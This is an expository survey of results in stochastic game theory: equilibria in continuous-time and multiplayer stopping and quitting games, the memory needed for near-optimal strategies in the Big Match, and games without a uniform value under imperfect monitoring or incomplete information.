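In continuous time, the players can stop at any moment rather than at numbered stages. As in Neveu's game, $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ are the payoffs at time $t$ if Player 1 stops alone, Player 2 stops alone or both stop, respectively. Rida Laraki and Eilon Solan proved in 2005 that the zero-sum game has a value in randomized strategies if these payoffs are bounded and right-continuous. Right-continuity means that each payoff just after any moment is close to its value at that moment.

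Laraki and Solan (2018), in *Equilibrium in Two-Player Non-Zero-Sum Dynkin Games in Continuous Time*, explain that the players need only a simple kind of randomisation. A player who wants to stop at time $t$ can stop at a random moment between $t$ and $t+\delta$. The payoffs hardly change during this delay, and the opponent has zero probability of stopping at exactly the same moment. If $a_t=b_t=1$ and $c_t=0$ for all $t$, Player 1 receives 1 with probability one. Player 1 therefore has an optimal strategy in continuous time, but only near-optimal ones in the discrete-time version.

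The same device shows that the value $v_t$ always lies between $a_t$ and $b_t$, since either player can force one of these outcomes, up to a small error. Player 2 can also stop at once, so $v_t$ is at most the larger of $b_t$ and $c_t$. By these two bounds, it is near-optimal for Player 1 to wait until $a_t$ is at least $v_t-\eta$.

Before that moment $a_t$ is below $v_t$, so $b_t$ must be at least $v_t$, and Player 2 gains nothing by stopping. When the moment comes, Player 1 stops after a short random delay if $b_t\ge v_t$. If $b_t<v_t$, the second bound gives $c_t\ge v_t$, and Player 1 stops immediately. In both cases Player 1 gets at least about $v_t-\eta$. The value is a submartingale while Player 1 waits, and Laraki and Solan prove that Player 1 loses nothing in expectation if the moment never comes.

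### Rules that depend only on the current state

A player who uses a random delay has to remember when the delay began. If the payoffs depend on a Markov process, whose future depends on the past only through its current state, can the players decide when to stop by looking only at that state?

Christensen and colleagues studied a class of stopping rules for discounted games in discrete time. They proved that if the process has countably many states and the payoffs satisfy an integrability condition, the players can choose rules from this class so that neither gains by changing strategy, even if the game is not zero-sum. Without discounting, such an exact equilibrium may not exist, as the stop-or-continue game shows.

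Christensen and Lindensjö (2024), in *General Markovian randomized equilibrium existence and construction in zero-sum Dynkin games*, study continuous-time games in which the process is a one-dimensional diffusion, a continuous random motion along an interval. Instead of a probability of stopping at each stage, each player chooses a stopping rate that depends on the current position, and a set of positions at which to stop immediately. For example, with $a_t=b_t=1$ and $c_t=0$, Player 1 can stop at any constant positive rate. A player can also concentrate the rate at single points, so that the chance of having stopped grows with the time the process spends near them.

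For every ε, Christensen and Lindensjö construct one pair of such rules that is near-optimal from every starting position. The three payoffs can be in any order, and the order can change, but only finitely often within any bounded closed part of the interval. They also make assumptions about the smoothness and size of the payoffs and about how the process behaves near the ends of the interval. They give examples in which no exact equilibrium of this kind exists, and in which rules without randomisation are not even near-optimal.

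### When the players' interests are not opposed

When players have separate payoffs, one player's gain need not be another's loss, and there is no single value to secure. An ε-equilibrium gives each player a strategy such that nobody can gain more than ε by changing only their own. It is uniform if the same strategies form an ε-equilibrium in every sufficiently long game. In a zero-sum game, any pair of ε-optimal strategies, one for each player, forms a 2ε-equilibrium.

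Vrieze and Thuijsman (1989), in *On Equilibria in Repeated Games With Absorbing States*, proved that every two-player absorbing game with finitely many actions has a uniform ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. They start from stationary equilibria of the discounted games, whose existence Fink had proved. As the discount rate λ goes to 0 along a suitable sequence, the strategies converge to a pair $(x,y)$ and the payoffs to $(G_1,G_2)$. Each $G_i$ is at least the value of the zero-sum game in which the other player tries to minimize player $i$'s payoff, so each player can threaten to punish the other by playing near-optimally in that game. The proof then has three cases.

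1. If $x$ and $y$ lead to absorption, the players use them until absorption is almost certain. If play is still going on after that, they punish each other.
2. If $x$ and $y$ never lead to absorption but give each player at least $G_i$, the players use them forever. Each checks how often the other chooses each action and starts punishing if the frequencies drift too far from the plan.
3. If $x$ and $y$ never lead to absorption and give someone, say Player 1, less than $G_1$, the limit has lost something, as it does in the stop-or-continue game. Vrieze and Thuijsman recover it by splitting Player 2's discounted strategy into actions that keep play going against $x$ and actions that may end it. $G_1$ is an average of what Player 1 gets against the two parts, so the second part must give Player 1 at least $G_1$. They build Player 2's equilibrium strategy from both parts.

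Sylvain Sorin had already shown that limits of discounted equilibrium payoffs need not be equilibrium payoffs of the long game. The limits help to construct an equilibrium but do not determine its payoffs. In zero-sum games, by contrast, the limit of $v_\lambda$ is the uniform value. Nicolas Vieille extended the existence theorem to all finite two-player stochastic games in 2000.

### A quitting game with three players

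In a quitting game, each player either continues or quits at every stage, and the game ends as soon as anyone quits. Solan and Vohra (1999), in *Correlated Equilibrium, Public Signalling and Absorbing Games*, discuss this example, which Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze published in 1997:

| Who quits first | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 alone | 1 | 3 | 0 |
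| Player 2 alone | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Player 3 alone | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three, or nobody ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The game looks the same to each player, but it is not an ε-equilibrium for small ε if everyone quits with the same tiny probability at each stage. Each player then expects about $(1+3+0)/3=4/3$, while a player who switches to never quitting gets 0 or 3 with equal probability, an average of 3/2.

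Taking turns works. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 at the first stage, Player 2 at the second, Player 3 at the third, and then the cycle repeats. The expected payoffs at the start are 1, 2 and 1. After one stage without quitting, the roles move round by one player and the expected payoffs become 1, 1 and 2. This agrees with

$$\tfrac12(1,3,0)+\tfrac12(1,1,2)=(1,2,1).$$

At the first stage, Player 1 gets 1 from quitting and expects 1 from waiting. If Player 2 quits, that player gets 0 or 1 with equal probability, which is less than the 2 expected from waiting. If Player 3 quits, that player gets 1 whether or not Player 1 also quits, which is no better than waiting. The same comparisons apply at every later stage with the roles rotated. No player can gain by never quitting either, because the other two will eventually end the game, so the equilibrium is exact.

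Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze proved that no uniform equilibrium gives all three players the same payoff. Solan and Vohra gave each player an expected payoff of 4/3 by adding a mediator who picks one player at random and privately tells that player to quit at the first stage. The chosen player gets 1 by obeying and cannot get more by quitting later or never. The others expect 3/2 if they continue and 1/2 if they quit. The message has to be private because if everyone knew that Player 1 was about to quit, Player 3 would quit too and get 1 instead of 0. Solan and Vohra also proved that every absorbing game, with any number of players, has an ε-equilibrium with private messages sent before play begins.

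### Public random signals

A weaker kind of help is a public signal, a fresh random number that all players see before each stage. Game theorists call an ε-equilibrium with such signals a sunspot ε-equilibrium. *Quitting Games and Linear Complementarity Problems* (2017) proves that every quitting game has a sunspot ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0.

The proof looks at the payoffs when one player quits alone. Subtract from each player's payoffs the amount that player gets by quitting alone. For any payoffs $q$ that the players expect if nobody quits, we then look for probabilities $z_0$ of continuing and $z_i$ that player $i$ quits alone, such that

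$$w=z_0\,q+\sum_i z_i R_i,\qquad w_i\ge0,\qquad w_i=0\ \text{ whenever } z_i>0.$$

Here $R_i$ lists everyone's adjusted payoffs when player $i$ quits alone. The conditions mean that nobody would prefer to quit immediately, and that anyone who is supposed to quit doesn't mind doing so. If a solution exists for every $q$, the matrix with columns $R_i$ is called a Q-matrix. Munk and Solan, in *Sunspot Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Two-Dimensions Quitting Absorbing Games*, describe the two cases for games with positive payoffs. If the matrix is a Q-matrix, the signals determine whose turn it is to quit, and at most one player at a time may quit, and does so with small probability. If it is not, the players can use a stationary strategy that ends the game, together with threats of punishment.

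Sometimes the players can produce the signal themselves. If two players each choose between two harmless actions with equal probability, their choices match with probability 1/2, and neither player can change that probability alone. *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins* (2018) uses lotteries of this general kind to replace the outside signal in a class of games where at least two players have several ways to continue.

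Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, use a different feature of the rules, which is that some players can end the game only by acting together. Suppose that two players can end the game only by making a rare choice at the same stage. If each makes that choice 1% of the time, absorption takes about 10,000 stages on average. Each player makes the choice about 100 times in that period, often enough for the others to check its frequency and punish a player who deviates. Solan and Vieille assume that the game pays nothing before absorption and a positive amount to everyone afterwards. They link any two non-absorbing combinations of actions that differ in one player's action, and prove that an equilibrium payoff exists if every linked group contains a mixture of actions from which several players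 can end the game only together. They build the strategies backwards in blocks, so that each block is nearly an equilibrium given the payoffs expected from the next.

### Stopping games with separate payoffs

In a quitting game, the payoffs are the same at every stage. Eran Shmaya and Eilon Solan proved in 2004 that two-player stopping games in discrete time have an ε-equilibrium even if the payoffs are random and vary from stage to stage, provided the largest absolute payoff has a finite expectation.

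Their main tool is easiest to follow when the players know all payoffs in advance. Any two stages $k<l$ define a loop in which play runs from stage $k$ to stage $l-1$ and goes back to stage $k$ if nobody has stopped. They label the pair $(k,l)$ with the payoffs of one ε-equilibrium of this loop, rounded so that only finitely many labels are possible. By Ramsey's theorem, there is an infinite sequence of stages $k_1<k_2<\dots$ in which all pairs have the same label.

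The players use the equilibrium of the loop from $k_1$ to $k_2$, then the one from $k_2$ to $k_3$, and so on. The first loop's equilibrium is for a game in which play returns to $k_1$ if nobody stops, but here play moves on to $k_2$. The expected payoffs at $k_1$ and $k_2$ are almost the same, so the players' incentives hardly change. The small differences could still add up over infinitely many loops, so the proof also needs a lower bound on the probability that play ends in each loop.

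Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026), in *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, explain how Shmaya and Solan's argument works with random payoffs. Games on finite trees replace the loops, random stopping times replace the fixed stages, and a stochastic version of Ramsey's theorem gives the sequence. When the lower bound fails, the players have a simpler equilibrium in which one of them stops with small probability whenever stopping alone gives that player the highest payoff.

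In the simple case with more players, the matrix of payoffs for stopping alone is close to a Q-matrix, and the players need signals to take turns. Simon and colleagues obtain these signals from information the players already receive. If everyone sees a fair coin toss at each stage, a long enough run of future tosses can replace any public random number. They prove that an ε-equilibrium exists for any number of players if, at every stage, the information still to come is rich enough to do this. Tosses that land heads with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are not rich enough, because the players have a positive chance of seeing only tails.

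Simon and colleagues prove existence without this condition for every three-player stopping game, because three players can follow a fixed cycle, much as in the quitting game above. Whether existence holds without it for four or more players was still open in November 2026.

In continuous time, Laraki and Solan prove that every two-player stopping game with bounded, right-continuous payoffs has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. Their proof uses short random delays and near-optimal strategies from two zero-sum games, one for each player's payoffs. The players don't need to randomise if each player's payoff when both stop together always lies between that player's payoffs when only one or only the other stops. But in 2005, Laraki, Solan and Vieille found a three-player game with constant payoffs that has no ε-equilibrium for small ε. Simon and colleagues point out that the argument for non-existence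 still applies if the players observe common random signals.

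## How much memory a near-optimal strategy needs

In Neveu's stopping game, Player 1 can play near-optimally without any record of past moves. In the Big Match, a strategy that depends only on the stage number guarantees only 0, so Player 1 must remember something about Player 2's choices. Blackwell and Ferguson's counter is enough, but it can grow without limit. Since 2016, researchers have found near-optimal strategies that need much less memory.

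### Memory states and a clock

A memory-based strategy has a set of memory states and two rules. The action rule gives Player 1's mixed action in each memory state. The updating rule selects the next memory state, possibly at random, based on the current one and the actions just played. In games with several states, both rules may also depend on the current state of the game. If the rules may also depend on the stage number, the strategy has a clock. Stationary and Markov strategies both have one memory state, but only Markov strategies have a clock.

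The usual measure of memory is the number of memory states that Player 1 might use in the first $n$ stages. Its base-2 logarithm, rounded up, is the number of bits needed to store the current state. The counter in Blackwell and Ferguson's 1968 strategy goes up or down by one at each stage, so it can take at most $2n-1$ values by stage $n$. Storing it takes 21 bits for a game of a million stages.

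This measure doesn't count the clock, although a clock that runs to stage $n$ needs $n$ states. Results about strategies with a clock therefore describe how much Player 1 must remember about the play, not Player 1's total memory.

### A fixed number of memory states without a clock

Suppose Player 1 saves memory by capping the 1968 counter at 100. If Player 2 always chooses 0, the counter reaches 100 and stays there. Player 1 then absorbs with probability $1/101^2$ at each stage, and is certain to lose eventually.

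If Player 1 avoids this by never absorbing at 100, Player 2 can choose 1 with probability 1% at each stage and 0 otherwise. The counter then keeps dropping below 100, where Player 1 takes small risks, so Player 1 eventually absorbs with probability one and loses 99% of the time.

Player 2 can hold any strategy with a fixed number of memory states and no clock to a long-run payoff near zero. The argument is a simple case of one that Hansen and colleagues used in 2016 for slowly growing memories. Player 2 first chooses 1 with a small probability ε at each stage. A memory state is dead if Player 1 will never predict 1 after reaching it, whatever Player 2 does. From any other memory state, Player 1 has at least a fixed positive chance of absorbing within a fixed number of stages, because the strategy has only finitely many different probabilities. So after enough stages, Player 1 has almost certainly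 absorbed or reached a dead state. Player 2 then chooses 1 forever. Player 1 scores nothing more from a dead state, and absorption before the switch brings a win only with probability ε, so Player 1's long-run payoff is hardly more than ε.

A very slowly growing memory helps Player 1 only if Player 1 also uses very small probabilities. Suppose Player 1 uses $f(T)$ memory states up to stage $T$, where $f$ grows without limit but slowly enough. Hansen and colleagues prove that Player 1 secures almost nothing if every positive probability in those states is at least $T^{-1/(2f(T))}$.

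### A clock with deterministic updating

With a clock, Player 1 can lower the probability of absorption as the match goes on. But if the updating rule is deterministic, Player 2 can work out Player 1's memory state at every stage. In 2016, Hansen and colleagues answered a question of Neyman's by proving that a strategy with a clock, deterministic updating and a fixed number $M$ of memory states still secures only 0.

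In their proof, Player 2 writes a plan as a table with one entry for each stage and memory state. Every entry is initially 0. Against any such plan, Player 1's memory follows a fixed path until absorption. Player 2 now revises the plan as follows:

1. If Player 1 averages less than a small number δ against the plan, Player 2 keeps it.
2. Otherwise, there is a positive chance that Player 1 never absorbs. The chance of absorption late on the path is therefore as small as Player 2 likes, just as it is against a Markov strategy.
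3. Player 2 changes the entries on that late part of the path to 1. Player 1's memory may now follow a different path and meet 0s again, so Player 2 returns to step 1.

Player 2 can start the $k$-th revision late enough that it adds at most $\delta/2^k$ to Player 1's chance of winning by absorption, so that chance stays below $\delta$. Each revision changes at least a fraction $\delta/M$ of all entries from 0 to 1 in the long run, because Player 1 can average $\delta$ only by meeting 0s that often. There are therefore at most $M/\delta$ revisions, and the final plan holds Player 1 below $\delta$.

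One consequence is that Player 1 cannot rely on remembering only the last $k$ stages, however large the fixed number $k$ is.

If the updating rule is deterministic and Player 1 has no clock, a useful strategy must add at least one reachable memory state per stage. If a stage adds no new reachable state, no later stage can add one either, so the memory is finite, which is not enough. Blackwell and Ferguson's 1968 counter is within a factor of two of this minimum.

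### Sampling Player 2's choices

Random updating lets Player 1 save memory by recording only a sample of Player 2's choices. Hansen and colleagues used this idea in 2016 to build a near-optimal strategy without a clock. Player 1 divides the match into epochs. Epoch $i$ lasts about $2^i$ stages and has $i$ parts. In each part, Player 1 samples $i^2$ stages at random and predicts 0 at the others.

At the sampled stages, Player 1 uses the counter $c$ for generalized Big Match games, which here rises after a 0 and falls after a 1. The counter starts each part at 0. For a small $\xi$, the probability of absorbing is $\xi^4(1-\xi)^{i+c}$ when $i+c>0$ and $\xi^4$ otherwise.

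If Player 1's running average keeps falling below 1/2 by some fixed margin, infinitely many parts contain too many 1s. In each of the later ones, Player 1 detects this from the sample with probability at least 1/2 and then absorbs with probability at least $\xi^4$, so absorption is certain eventually. The risk of absorbing at a bad time stays small because, in each part of epoch $i$, the probability of losing is at most $1/(1-\xi)$ times the probability of winning, plus $\xi^3(1-\xi)^i$. These added terms sum to at most $\xi$ over all parts of all epochs.

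Player 1 must remember the epoch, the part, the number of samples so far and the counter. This takes at most about $4i^6$ memory states up to the end of epoch $i$. Since $i$ is about $\log_2 n$ at stage $n$, the number of bits grows like $\log\log n$ instead of $\log n$. The bound holds only with high probability, because epoch lengths are random. It improves on the 1968 counter only after about two billion stages, but by stage $2^{100}$ Player 1 needs at most about 42 bits instead of 101.

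Longer epochs would make the memory grow as slowly as Player 1 likes, but Player 2 could then hide long runs of 1s among long runs of 0s in the same epoch. With such epochs, Hansen and colleagues can guarantee nearly 1/2 only for the upper limit of the running averages.

### Two memory states and a clock

Hansen and colleagues showed in 2018 that two memory states are enough in the Big Match if Player 1 has a clock and updates the memory at random. They published a revised proof in 2023. They use payoffs of −1 and 1, so the margins below are half of theirs.

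Player 1 again divides the match into epochs. Let η be a small number and let $p=1-\eta$. In an epoch of $s$ stages, Player 1 does the following:

1. Player 1 draws a stage at which to absorb. Stage $j$ comes up with probability $\eta p^{s-j}$, so later stages are more likely. With probability $p^s$, Player 1 draws no stage.
2. At each stage before the drawn one, Player 1 samples Player 2's choice with probability $1-p^2$. If the sampled choice is 0, Player 1 cancels the plan to absorb in this epoch.
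3. If the plan is still on at the drawn stage, Player 1 predicts 1. Player 1 predicts 0 at every other stage.

The two memory states are "plan on" and "plan off". Player 1 does not have to remember the drawn stage, because they can carry out the same plan one stage at a time. At each stage, the clock gives the probability that this stage is the drawn one, given that no earlier stage was.

Player 1 counts nothing, but the probability of absorption still depends on the same difference as in the 1968 strategy. Suppose that Player 2 has chosen 0 $a$ times and 1 $b$ times earlier in the epoch. Each 0 leaves the plan on with probability $p^2$. Since $j-1=a+b$, the probability of absorbing at stage $j$, judged from the start of the epoch, is

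$$\eta\,p^{s-j}\,p^{2a}=\eta\,p^{\,s-1+a-b}.$$

Each 0 multiplies this probability by $p$, and each 1 divides it by $p$.

To see what an epoch does to Player 1's prospects, give Player 1 a score of 1/2 while play continues, 1 after a win and $\eta/2$ after a loss. Suppose that $b-a$ rises from $m$ to $m+1$ when Player 2 chooses 1, and later falls back to $m$ when Player 2 chooses 0. The chance of absorbing at the 1 adds $\frac12\eta p^{s-1-m}$ to the expected score. The chance of absorbing at the 0 is $\eta p^{s-2-m}$, and each such loss costs $\frac12p$, so it takes away exactly the same amount. Only moves without a matching move in the other direction affect the total. If Player 2 chooses 1 $D$ more times than 0 over the whole epoch, where $D$ may be negative, the expected change in score is

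$$\tfrac12\left(p^{\,s-D}-p^{\,s}\right),$$

whatever the order of the choices. With η = 0.1 and 20 stages, this gives:

| Number of 1s among Player 2's 20 choices | Expected change in score |
|---|---|
| 20 | +0.439 |
| 15 | +0.114 |
| 12 | +0.032 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.021 |
| 5 | −0.040 |
| 0 | −0.053 |

The expected loss in an epoch is always less than $p^s/2$. If all epochs had the same length, these losses could still add up until Player 1 was almost certain to have lost. The epochs must therefore become longer, but slowly enough that Player 1 still has a good chance to punish Player 2 for choosing too many 1s. Hansen and colleagues make $p^{s_i}$ about $i^{-(1+\eta)}$, where $s_i$ is the length of epoch $i$. The lengths then grow like $\log i$, which has two effects:

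- **The losses have a finite sum.** They are at most about $i^{-(1+\eta)}$ in epoch $i$. By predicting 0 throughout a large number of early epochs, Player 1 can keep the total below $\eta/2$.
- **The possible gains have an infinite sum.** Call an epoch bad if $D\ge\eta s_i$. In a bad epoch, the first term of the formula is at least $\frac12i^{-(1-\eta^2)}$. These terms add up to infinity if a fixed fraction of all epochs is bad.

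Subtracting an upper bound on the total loss that later epochs can cause from the current score gives a submartingale against every sequence of choices. This submartingale rises by at least $\frac12i^{-(1-\eta^2)}$ on average in every bad epoch. It is bounded, so the expected sum of these rises is finite. Bad epochs therefore take up a vanishing fraction of the stages before absorption. In every other epoch without absorption, Player 1 averages more than $1/2-\eta/2$.

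The proof guarantees Player 1 at least $1/2-5\eta/2$ in every sufficiently long match, and the same bound holds for the lower limit of the running averages. For η = 0.1, the guarantee is 0.25, but the matches must be extremely long because Player 1 has to predict 0 for about $10^{23}$ stages before taking any risk. The 1968 counter starting at $N=1$ comes within 0.01 of the same guarantee after 50 stages.

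*Absorbing games with a clock and two bits of memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2021) extended the result to every absorbing game with finite or compact action sets, using a clock and three memory states.

Player 1 could also carry out the two-state strategy by remembering all of Player 2's choices in the current epoch, because they determine the probability of absorption. At stage $n$, this means remembering a number of recent stages proportional to $\log n$. Remembering a fixed number of recent stages is not enough.

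Hansen and colleagues cite a 2012 theorem by Yehuda Levy showing that Player 1 can still play near-optimally in every finite stochastic game after seeing the opponent's actions only with a delay, if the delay at stage $n$ is about $n/(\log n)^\beta$ for some $\beta>1$. In the Big Match, if the delay grows faster than $n/\log\log n$, Player 1 can guarantee almost nothing.

### When Player 2 can see the memory

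A strategy has private memory if Player 2 cannot see the current memory state, and public memory if Player 2 can. Memory that updates deterministically is public, because Player 2 can compute the memory state from the play.

The two-state strategy works only with private memory. If Player 2 could see the state, they would choose 0 while the plan was on and 1 while it was off, so absorption could only bring a loss. With η = 0.1, Player 1 would sample a 0 and cancel the plan after about five stages on average. By the time Player 1 begins to take risks, an epoch lasts about 550 stages, so Player 1 would score in only about 1% of those stages.

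*Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* proves that every strategy with a fixed number $M$ of public memory states fails in the Big Match, even with a clock and random updating. With random updating, the memory no longer follows a single path, so Player 2 has to revise the plan differently. At late stages where Player 1 still expects at least δ, Player 2 finds a memory state that Player 1 is fairly likely to be in and changes the plan's entry for that state from 0 to 1. Player 2 makes these changes late enough that they add very little to Player 1's chance of winning by absorption.

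Each stage has only $M$ entries to change, so at any given late stage at most $M+1$ of the successive plans leave Player 1 with $\delta$ or more. Before the match, Player 2 picks one plan at random from a list of more than $(M+1)/\delta$. Player 1 then expects less than $2\delta$ at every sufficiently late stage.

Player 1 can do much better if the public memory can grow. The same paper proves that in every finite stochastic game, Player 1 has a near-optimal strategy that needs no clock and, with high probability, uses a number of public memory states proportional to $\log n$. The strategy is a version of Mertens and Neyman's, in which Player 1 uses an account of past payoffs to choose a discount rate. In this version, the account can take only the values $A,\gamma A,\gamma^2A,\dots$, where $A$ is large and $\gamma$ is slightly above 1.

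At each stage, Player 1 moves the account up or down one level with a small probability, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For example, with γ = 1.01 and the account at 5,000, the next level is 5,050. If the account should rise by 0.5, Player 1 moves it up with probability 0.5/50, or 1%. The expected change equals the intended change, except where the account would fall below its lowest level. With this γ, about 1,390 levels cover the range from $A$ to a million times $A$.

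When the account is at $u$, Player 1 plays optimally for the discount rate $\lambda = 1/(u\ln^2u)$. Then $v_\lambda(k)-1/\ln u$ is a submartingale, where $k$ is the current state of the game. The proof uses only the expected change in the account given everything that has happened, so it holds whether or not Player 2 sees the account.

The guarantee covers all sufficiently long finite matches. It remains open whether Player 1 can also secure nearly the value for the lower limit of the running averages with so few public states, and whether $\log n$ is the smallest possible rate of growth.

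Public memory can have practical advantages when a computer plays the strategy and keeps backup copies of its memory. The computer can compare the copies to correct errors, and an opponent who reads one gains no advantage. If the memory were private, the opponent could exploit what they read.

### The assumptions side by side

In this table, an asterisk marks a bound that holds with high probability.

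| Game | Clock | Updating | Memory | Memory states by stage $n$ | Player 1 secures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Match | No | Deterministic | Public | At most $2n-1$ | Nearly 1/2 |
| Big Match | No | Random | Private | Any fixed number | 0 |
| Big Match | Yes | Deterministic | Public | Any fixed number | 0 |
| Big Match | Yes | Random | Public | Any fixed number | 0 |
| Big Match | Yes | Random | Private | 2 | Nearly 1/2 |
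| Any finite absorbing game | Yes | Random | Private | 3 | Nearly the value |
| Any finite absorbing game | No | Random | Private | A power of $\log n$* | Nearly the value |
| Any finite stochastic game | No | Random | Public | Proportional to $\log n$* | Nearly the value |

The strategies that succeed with a fixed number of memory states combine a clock, random updating and private memory. If any one of these is missing, Player 1 can guarantee only 0 in the Big Match, so the positive and negative results do not conflict. If the memory can grow like $\log n$, Player 1 needs neither a clock nor private memory. Nobody has determined whether a fixed number of private memory states and a clock are enough in every finite stochastic game.

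### An opponent who never changes

In all these results, Player 2 can change behaviour during the match. Grand-Clément and Vieille instead study stationary opponents. Their motivation comes from robust decision problems, in which a decision maker does not know the transition probabilities but assumes they stay fixed.

In the Big Match with a third choice, predicting 1 until the first tail works against such opponents. This strategy needs only two memory states and no clock, and its memory updates don't depend on either player's actions.

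Grand-Clément and Vieille prove that strategies of this kind are near-optimal against stationary opponents in every product absorbing game. In these games, absorption is possible exactly when Player 1 chooses a row from a fixed set and Player 2 chooses a column from a fixed set.

The game with the actions Top, Middle and Bottom is an example, because Bottom can lead to absorption in every column and the other rows never do. Player 1 can toss a fair coin before each stage, play Bottom until the first tail, and then mix Top and Middle equally forever. Each use of Bottom leads to absorption with probability 1/2, so Player 1 is absorbed with probability 1/3. If Player 2 chooses Right with probability $y$, the expected long-run average is

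$$\tfrac13\cdot6y+\tfrac23\cdot3(1-y)=2,$$

which is the limit value of the game. A Player 2 who can switch would choose Left until Player 1 had almost certainly stopped using Bottom, and then choose Right forever. Player 1 would then average almost nothing.

Outside product absorbing games, Player 1 may have to observe even a stationary opponent. In another example by Grand-Clément and Vieille, Player 2 has a third choice in the Big Match that ends the game at once with a permanent payoff of 1/2. The value is still 1/2. Suppose that Player 1 ignores Player 2's choices, and let $r$ be the probability that Player 1 would ever predict 1 if the game never ended. Player 2 has a good reply in each case:

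- If $r\ge2/3$, Player 2 always chooses 0, and Player 1 averages at most 1/3.
- If $r\le1/3$, Player 2 always chooses 1, and Player 1 again averages at most 1/3.
- If $r$ is between 1/3 and 2/3, Player 2 makes the third choice with a tiny probability at each stage and otherwise chooses 0. With probability close to $r$, Player 1 predicts 1 before the third choice comes up, and loses. Otherwise the game ends at 1/2, so Player 1 expects at most slightly more than 1/3.

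Player 1 can therefore secure nearly 1/2 in this game only by responding to Player 2's choices, even though Player 2 makes each choice with the same probabilities.

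## Games in which the limit value or the uniform value fails

Mertens and Neyman's theorem covers games with finitely many states and actions, in which both players see the current state and the stage payoffs. If we drop one of these conditions, the uniform value may not exist, and sometimes $v_n$ and $v_\lambda$ do not even converge.

### The Big Match without observed moves

Suppose Player 1 never learns what Player 2 has chosen. The optimal strategies for a known length or discount rate do not depend on observing Player 2's choices, so $v_n$ and $v_\lambda$ are still 1/2. If the length is unknown, Player 1 can guarantee only 0, while Player 2 still cannot hold the payoff below 1/2.

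The max-min is the largest amount that Player 1 can uniformly guarantee, provided that Player 2 has a reply to each of Player 1's strategies that holds the average payoff to that amount, up to ε, in all long enough games. The min-max is defined in the same way, with the players' roles exchanged. A uniform value exists only if the two are equal, but here the max-min is 0 and the min-max is 1/2.

### Partial information about the opponent's moves

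A player may observe play only partially, through a random signal that depends on the state and both actions. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2002), in *Stochastic Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, credit Coulomb with proving that every absorbing game with such signals has a max-min and a min-max. They extend this result to every finite stochastic game in which the players see the state but neither the opponent's action nor the stage payoff.

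Their formula for the max-min takes the worst case over whatever Player 1 cannot detect. Suppose Player 1 plays a mixed action $x$ in the λ-discounted game. Two mixed actions of Player 2 are indistinguishable if they lead to the same distribution of signals and next states under every action that Player 1 uses with probability at least $\lambda/\varepsilon$. In the first $1/\lambda$ stages, Player 1 uses a rarer action fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ times on average, which may be too few to tell the two apart reliably.

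Let $\tilde r(x,y)$ be the lowest expected stage payoff over all actions of Player 2 that Player 1 cannot distinguish from $y$. We replace the stage payoff in Shapley's recursion with $\tilde r$, solve the recursion, and let first λ and then ε go to 0. The limit is the max-min.

In the Big Match without signals, let $x$ be the probability that Player 1 predicts 1.

- If $x<\lambda/\varepsilon$, Player 1 cannot distinguish any of Player 2's actions. The formula therefore uses the stage payoff against a 1, which is only $x$, even when Player 2 chooses 0 and absorption would bring a loss. The solution is at most $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$.
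- If $x\ge\lambda/\varepsilon$, Player 2 can simply choose 0. Player 1 then absorbs with a loss so early that the solution is at most $\lambda/x$, and therefore at most ε.

Both bounds go to 0. Now suppose that at every stage Player 1 sees a signal that correctly reports Player 2's choice 60% of the time. If Player 2 chooses 1 with probability $y$, the signal is 1 with probability $0.4+0.2y$, so different values of $y$ are distinguishable. Then $\tilde r$ is the ordinary stage payoff, and the max-min is 1/2. Accuracy of 51% would also be enough, although Player 1 might need a much longer match to benefit from it.

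Player 1 secures the max-min with a version of Mertens and Neyman's strategy that uses estimated payoffs. Player 1 divides the game into blocks, looks for the mixed actions of Player 2 that best fit the signals in each block, and takes the worst payoff consistent with those actions as the estimate. The max-min does not depend on what Player 2 observes.

### When only one player knows the payoffs

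In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler proved that a repeated game has a uniform value when one of several payoff tables is chosen at random at the start and only Player 1 learns which. Sorin combined this kind of uncertainty with the Big Match and found games with no uniform value.

Sorin's *"Big Match" with Lack of Information on one Side (Part I)* gives an example in which both players see all moves, but only Player 1 knows whether they are playing table A or table B.

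| | A: Left | A: Right | B: Left | B: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stops** | 1* | 0* | 0* | 0* |
| **Player 1 continues** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In table B, Player 1 never has a reason to stop. In table A, Player 1 can score only by stopping when Player 2 chooses Left. Player 2 would like to choose Right in A and Left in B, but doesn't know which table applies.

Let the two tables be equally likely, and consider a long match of known length, with time running from 0 to 1. If Player 2 chooses Left with probability $f(t)$ at time $t$, stopping then is worth $(1-t)f(t)$ in table A. Player 2 can make this equal to a constant $k$ by taking $f(t)=k/(1-t)$ until time $1-k$, and choosing Left from then on. In table B, Player 1 receives

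$$\int_0^{1-k}\Big(1-\frac{k}{1-t}\Big)dt=1-k+k\ln k.$$

The average over the two tables is $\frac12(1+k\ln k)$, which is smallest at $k=1/e$. Player 2 can therefore hold the payoff to $\frac12(1-1/e)$, or about 0.316.

Player 1 can secure the same amount. In table A, Player 1 stops at a random time with density $1/(1-t)$ between 0 and $1-1/e$. During that period, Player 2 loses points at an expected rate of 1/2 whether they choose Left, which loses points in table A, or Right, which loses points in table B.

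If table A has probability $p$, the limit value is $(1-p)(1-e^{-p/(1-p)})$. At $p=1/2$ this is transcendental, meaning it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients. Bewley and Kohlberg's algebra shows that ordinary finite stochastic games with rational data cannot have a transcendental limit value.

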